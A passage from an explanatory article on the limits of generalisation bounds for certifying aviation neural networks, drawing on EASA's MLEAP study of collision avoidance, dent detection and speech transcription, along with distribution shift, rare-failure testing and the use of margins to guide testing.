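They then designed a smaller network with about 425,000 parameters, which reduced Catoni's PAC-Bayes bound from 14.4 to 0.8 and test accuracy from 91% to 89%. Adding the training loss of 0.24 gives an upper limit of about 1.04 on the average loss. The contractors interpret a loss of 1 as an average probability of 37% for the correct label. This limit does not rule out any error rate, because a network that assigned 49% probability to the correct label and 51% to a wrong label on every image would always be wrong, yet its loss would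 be only 0.71.

The study next applied four of the bounds to three aviation tasks. ACAS Xu is a system that tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The other two tasks are finding dents in photographs of aircraft and transcribing air traffic control speech. The remaining bounds needed information from the training runs that was missing, or were vacuous from the outset. These are the values for the trained networks:

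| Bound | Collision avoidance, about 13,000 parameters | Dent detection, 7 million parameters | Speech transcription, 310 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Zhang | 0.1 | 4,642 | 7 |
| Catoni | 0.014 | 52 | 2,255 |
| McAllester | 0.06 | 15 | 90 |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin | 0.008 | 468 | 16,425 |

Catoni's bound shows why the values differ so much. For a loss between 0 and $C$, it limits the gap with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ to

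$$\frac{\lambda C^2}{8N}+\frac{K+\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\lambda},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $K$ measures how far training moved the distribution over weights from the one chosen beforehand, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that the user picks. With the best $\lambda$, and leaving out the small term in $\varepsilon$, this is $C\sqrt{K/(2N)}$. Suppose that $C$ is 1 and $K$ equals the number of parameters. A network with 13,000 parameters and 13 million examples then has a limit of 0.02, while one with seven million parameters and 1,000 examples has a limit of 59. The contractors estimate that tight bounds for the large networks would take more than a billion training examples.

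Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude in *MLEAP*, the study's executive summary, that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. "Moderately sized" overstates how large the networks can be, since the bounds were already too loose for clothing classifiers with half a million parameters. Even for collision avoidance, the result depended on the choice of bound. When the contractors retrained one of the ACAS Xu networks, five of the nine bounds they calculated were between 1.6 and 3.6. One of the five was Lin and Zhang's bound, which was 2.2 for the retrained network but is 0.1 in the table.

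Collision avoidance is also an unusual task because ACAS Xu already has a table of about 600 million entries that gives the correct instruction for each combination of positions, headings and speeds. The 45 networks in the study compress this table to save memory, and each learned from more than 13 million entries. A developer can therefore check a network against every entry and count the disagreements, without needing a bound. Flight conditions between entries are harder to check, but a bound for examples drawn from the table does not cover them either.

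A network with a small average loss can still give the wrong instruction. The ACAS Xu networks estimate a cost for each of five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the drone follows the one with the lowest cost. EASA's contractors point out that the costs can be very close. If two costs differ by 1%, errors of slightly more than 0.5% in opposite directions can reverse their order. In one simulation, a network recommended a sharp turn when the other aircraft was far away and the table recommended a gentle one.

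The study also found that comparing a bound with test results is a weak check, because any network whose measured gap is below the bound passes. A network with a bound of 16,425 passes easily. The contractors acknowledge that such a result meets the objective as written but gives no confidence that performance will hold on new data. They recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation, conformal prediction and a close analysis of errors.

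### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first guidance for machine learning in December 2021, covering systems that assist a person. A second edition in March 2024 added systems that work in a team with people and make some decisions under human oversight. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the June 2026 edition also covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

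This guidance is not yet law. EASA proposed its first rules for AI in November 2025, with general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026. AVweb reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

Individual products can be certified before the general rules are in place. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites the agency's AI programme manager as saying that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. The operator would then have to keep justifying the approval with new evidence.

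### Do the inputs in use come from the same source?

The argument from margins to safety assumes that the inputs met in use follow the same distribution as the training data. Defining an operating domain helps by limiting which conditions may occur, but it doesn't limit how often each one occurs. Suppose the drone's classifier misses 0.5% of aircraft in ordinary daylight and 20% when the sun is low and in front of the camera. If low sun makes up 1% of the test data, the overall miss rate is 0.7%. An operator who mostly flies west in the evening could stay within the approved domain and still meet low sun in 20% of encounters, which would raise the overall miss rate to 4.4%.

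This problem appeared in the MLEAP study's own data. Airbus had trained a speech recogniser only on recordings from French airports, and it performed worse on a wider range of accents. Trying to broaden the data can also cause a mismatch. When EASA's contractors added rotated and shifted copies of the clothing images to the training set, the test loss fell until the set reached 100,000 images and then rose again. They attribute the rise to the growing share of altered images, which made the training set less representative of the test set.

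A runtime monitor can catch some unfamiliar inputs, but the safety argument must then account for the monitor's error rate. Suppose the camera delivers ten frames per second, one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95% of those. It then misses about one unfamiliar frame every five and a half hours. The monitor also cannot detect when familiar conditions simply become more frequent, unless it counts them over time.

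A failure rate describes how often failures occur when nobody is trying to cause them, and an adversary deliberately breaks that assumption. If the classifier overlooks aircraft with a colour pattern that only one in a million has, a random test will almost certainly miss the fault, and a bound on the average error will barely change. But an attacker who discovers the pattern can paint a drone with it, and the classifier will then miss that drone every time. Certificates of stability rule out some attacks that make small changes to the input, but they do not cover a change as large as repainting the drone. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a model can also contain a hidden fault that ordinary test statistics do not reveal.

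### Is a low average error what safety requires?

An average counts every mistake equally, although some mistakes do far more harm than others. In the MLEAP study, one damage detector was tested on six images showing 13 lightning strikes. Its precision was 98.9%, so nearly everything it reported was damage, but it found only five of the strikes, a recall of 38.5%. EASA's contractors describe it as 98% accurate and above the project's 95% target, though they concede that it struggles to find all the damage. Six images are too few to estimate either figure well, but precision is the wrong measure for an inspector whose main concern is damage that nobody has noticed. The detector's high scores for the strikes it found also provide no information about the ones it missed.

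With calibrated probabilities, a system can take unequal harms into account. If missing an aircraft is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the drone should react whenever the probability of an aircraft exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The calibration has to be accurate at 0.1%, where it is hard to check. Among 10,000 labelled frames with that probability, only about ten would show an aircraft, and chance alone could easily make the count seven or thirteen.

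Mistakes also do more harm when they come in succession. Suppose the drone's classifier misses an aircraft in 10% of frames, and a filter raises the alarm unless the classifier misses the aircraft in ten frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the aircraft is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. Suppose instead that in 1% of encounters the aircraft flies in front of the sun and the classifier misses it in every frame, while in the other encounters it misses about 9% of frames independently. The average miss rate over all frames is still 10%, but the drone misses one aircraft in 100. Testers cannot distinguish the two cases from a test set of individual frames unless they know which frames come from the same encounter.

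In a system that steers, each output affects the next input. EASA's contractors describe an encounter, analysed by Bak and Tran in 2022, in which an ACAS Xu network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before a near-collision. At that moment, the angle describing the other aircraft's position jumped from one end of its numerical range to the other, although that aircraft had hardly moved. The jump is a likely cause of the near-collision. Testers have to simulate whole encounters to find such failures, because the danger comes from the sequence of instructions.

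### Failures too rare to test for

Even a test that uses whole flights and counts only serious failures cannot show that a system's failure rate is as low as aviation requires. If a system fails at a constant rate of $r$ per hour, the probability that it runs for $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-rT}$. This probability falls to 5% when $rT$ is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion hours, testers therefore need about three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 340,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

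Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish such rates for software. They also considered running several separately written programs side by side, so that a disaster happens only if all of them fail together. Calculating the combined failure rate then requires assuming that the programs fail independently, and checking this assumption at such low rates would again take an infeasible amount of testing.

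Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If we have little other evidence about a system, then after $t$ hours without a failure there is only about an even chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without one. A system that has passed a 10,000-hour test may be far more reliable than that, but the test alone cannot show it.

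Margin bounds do not avoid this limit, because they need even more examples than a direct test. They also bound the error rate per prediction. At ten frames per second, the classifier makes 36,000 predictions an hour, so an error rate of 0.1% means 36 mistakes an hour. If any mistake could cause a catastrophe, the permitted error rate would be about three in 100 trillion predictions.

### Error bounds inside a larger safety argument

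These numbers are a strong objection to certifying a system by its classifier's error alone, but engineers who want to use error bounds usually propose something more modest. In the drone example, the classifier only has to detect 99% of the aircraft on a collision course, because such encounters are rare and a radio receiver provides a second chance to detect them. Detecting every aircraft in 299 independent test encounters supports that figure with 95% confidence. EASA's contractors add that the certification rule for large aeroplanes already allows uncertainty if developers make conservative assumptions, and that a measured limit on generalisation could be one of them.

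The calculation has to allow for the possibility that the limit is wrong. At 95% confidence, a cautious engineer might assume a 5% chance that the limit is wrong and that the classifier then misses everything. The miss rate would rise from 1% to $0.95\times1\%+0.05\times100\%$, or almost 6%. With 99.9% confidence it would be 1.1%, and the test would need 688 encounters instead of 299. A test alone does not provide the probability that the limit is wrong, so the engineer also needs prior evidence about the classifier.

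The harder step is multiplying by the radio receiver's failure rate. The example assumes that the receiver overlooks one in 1,000 of the aircraft that the classifier misses, but someone has to measure this rate on aircraft that the classifier really misses. Small gliders are difficult to see, and some carry no transmitter. If gliders without transmitters make up a tenth of the aircraft that the classifier misses, the receiver overlooks at least a tenth of the missed aircraft, and the overall failure rate is at least 100 times the permitted rate. Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming independent failures also applies to the camera and the radio.

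A filter that uses the classifier's probabilities faces the same problem. Suppose an aircraft is initially as likely to be present as absent, and a calibrated classifier reports a probability of 0.9 from one frame, which corresponds to odds of nine to one. If a second frame provides independent evidence of the same strength, the odds become 81 to one. Ten such frames give odds of about 3.5 billion to one, which looks like the certainty aviation requires. But ten nearly identical frames provide hardly more evidence than one, so the correct odds are still close to nine to one. Developers can use these probabilities in a safety argument only if they also measure how strongly the errors in successive frames depend on each other.

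Margins and confidence scores have other uses that require weaker assumptions. An operator can monitor how often the classifier has low confidence and investigate if the share suddenly doubles, although an unchanged share does not prove that the error is unchanged. Developers can also use bounds to compare designs before training, but this had mixed results in the MLEAP study. Among the fully connected clothing classifiers, the bounds favoured the network with the fewest layers, while the search for the best training settings favoured one with 11 layers.

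The best-supported use of margins is in choosing tests. EASA's contractors propose calculating them to locate the areas near the boundaries between labels, where testers should look most closely. Margins can also make an estimate of the average error more precise. Suppose the margin is small on 5% of inputs, and the classifier errs on 20% of those but only 0.1% of the rest, for an overall error of 1.1%. A random sample of 1,000 inputs estimates this with a standard error of 0.33 percentage points. If testers instead label 500 inputs with small margins and 500 others, and weight the two results by how common each group is in use, the standard error falls to 0.16 points. The estimate remains valid even if margins turn out to be a poor guide to mistakes, but it may then be less precise than one from a simple random sample.
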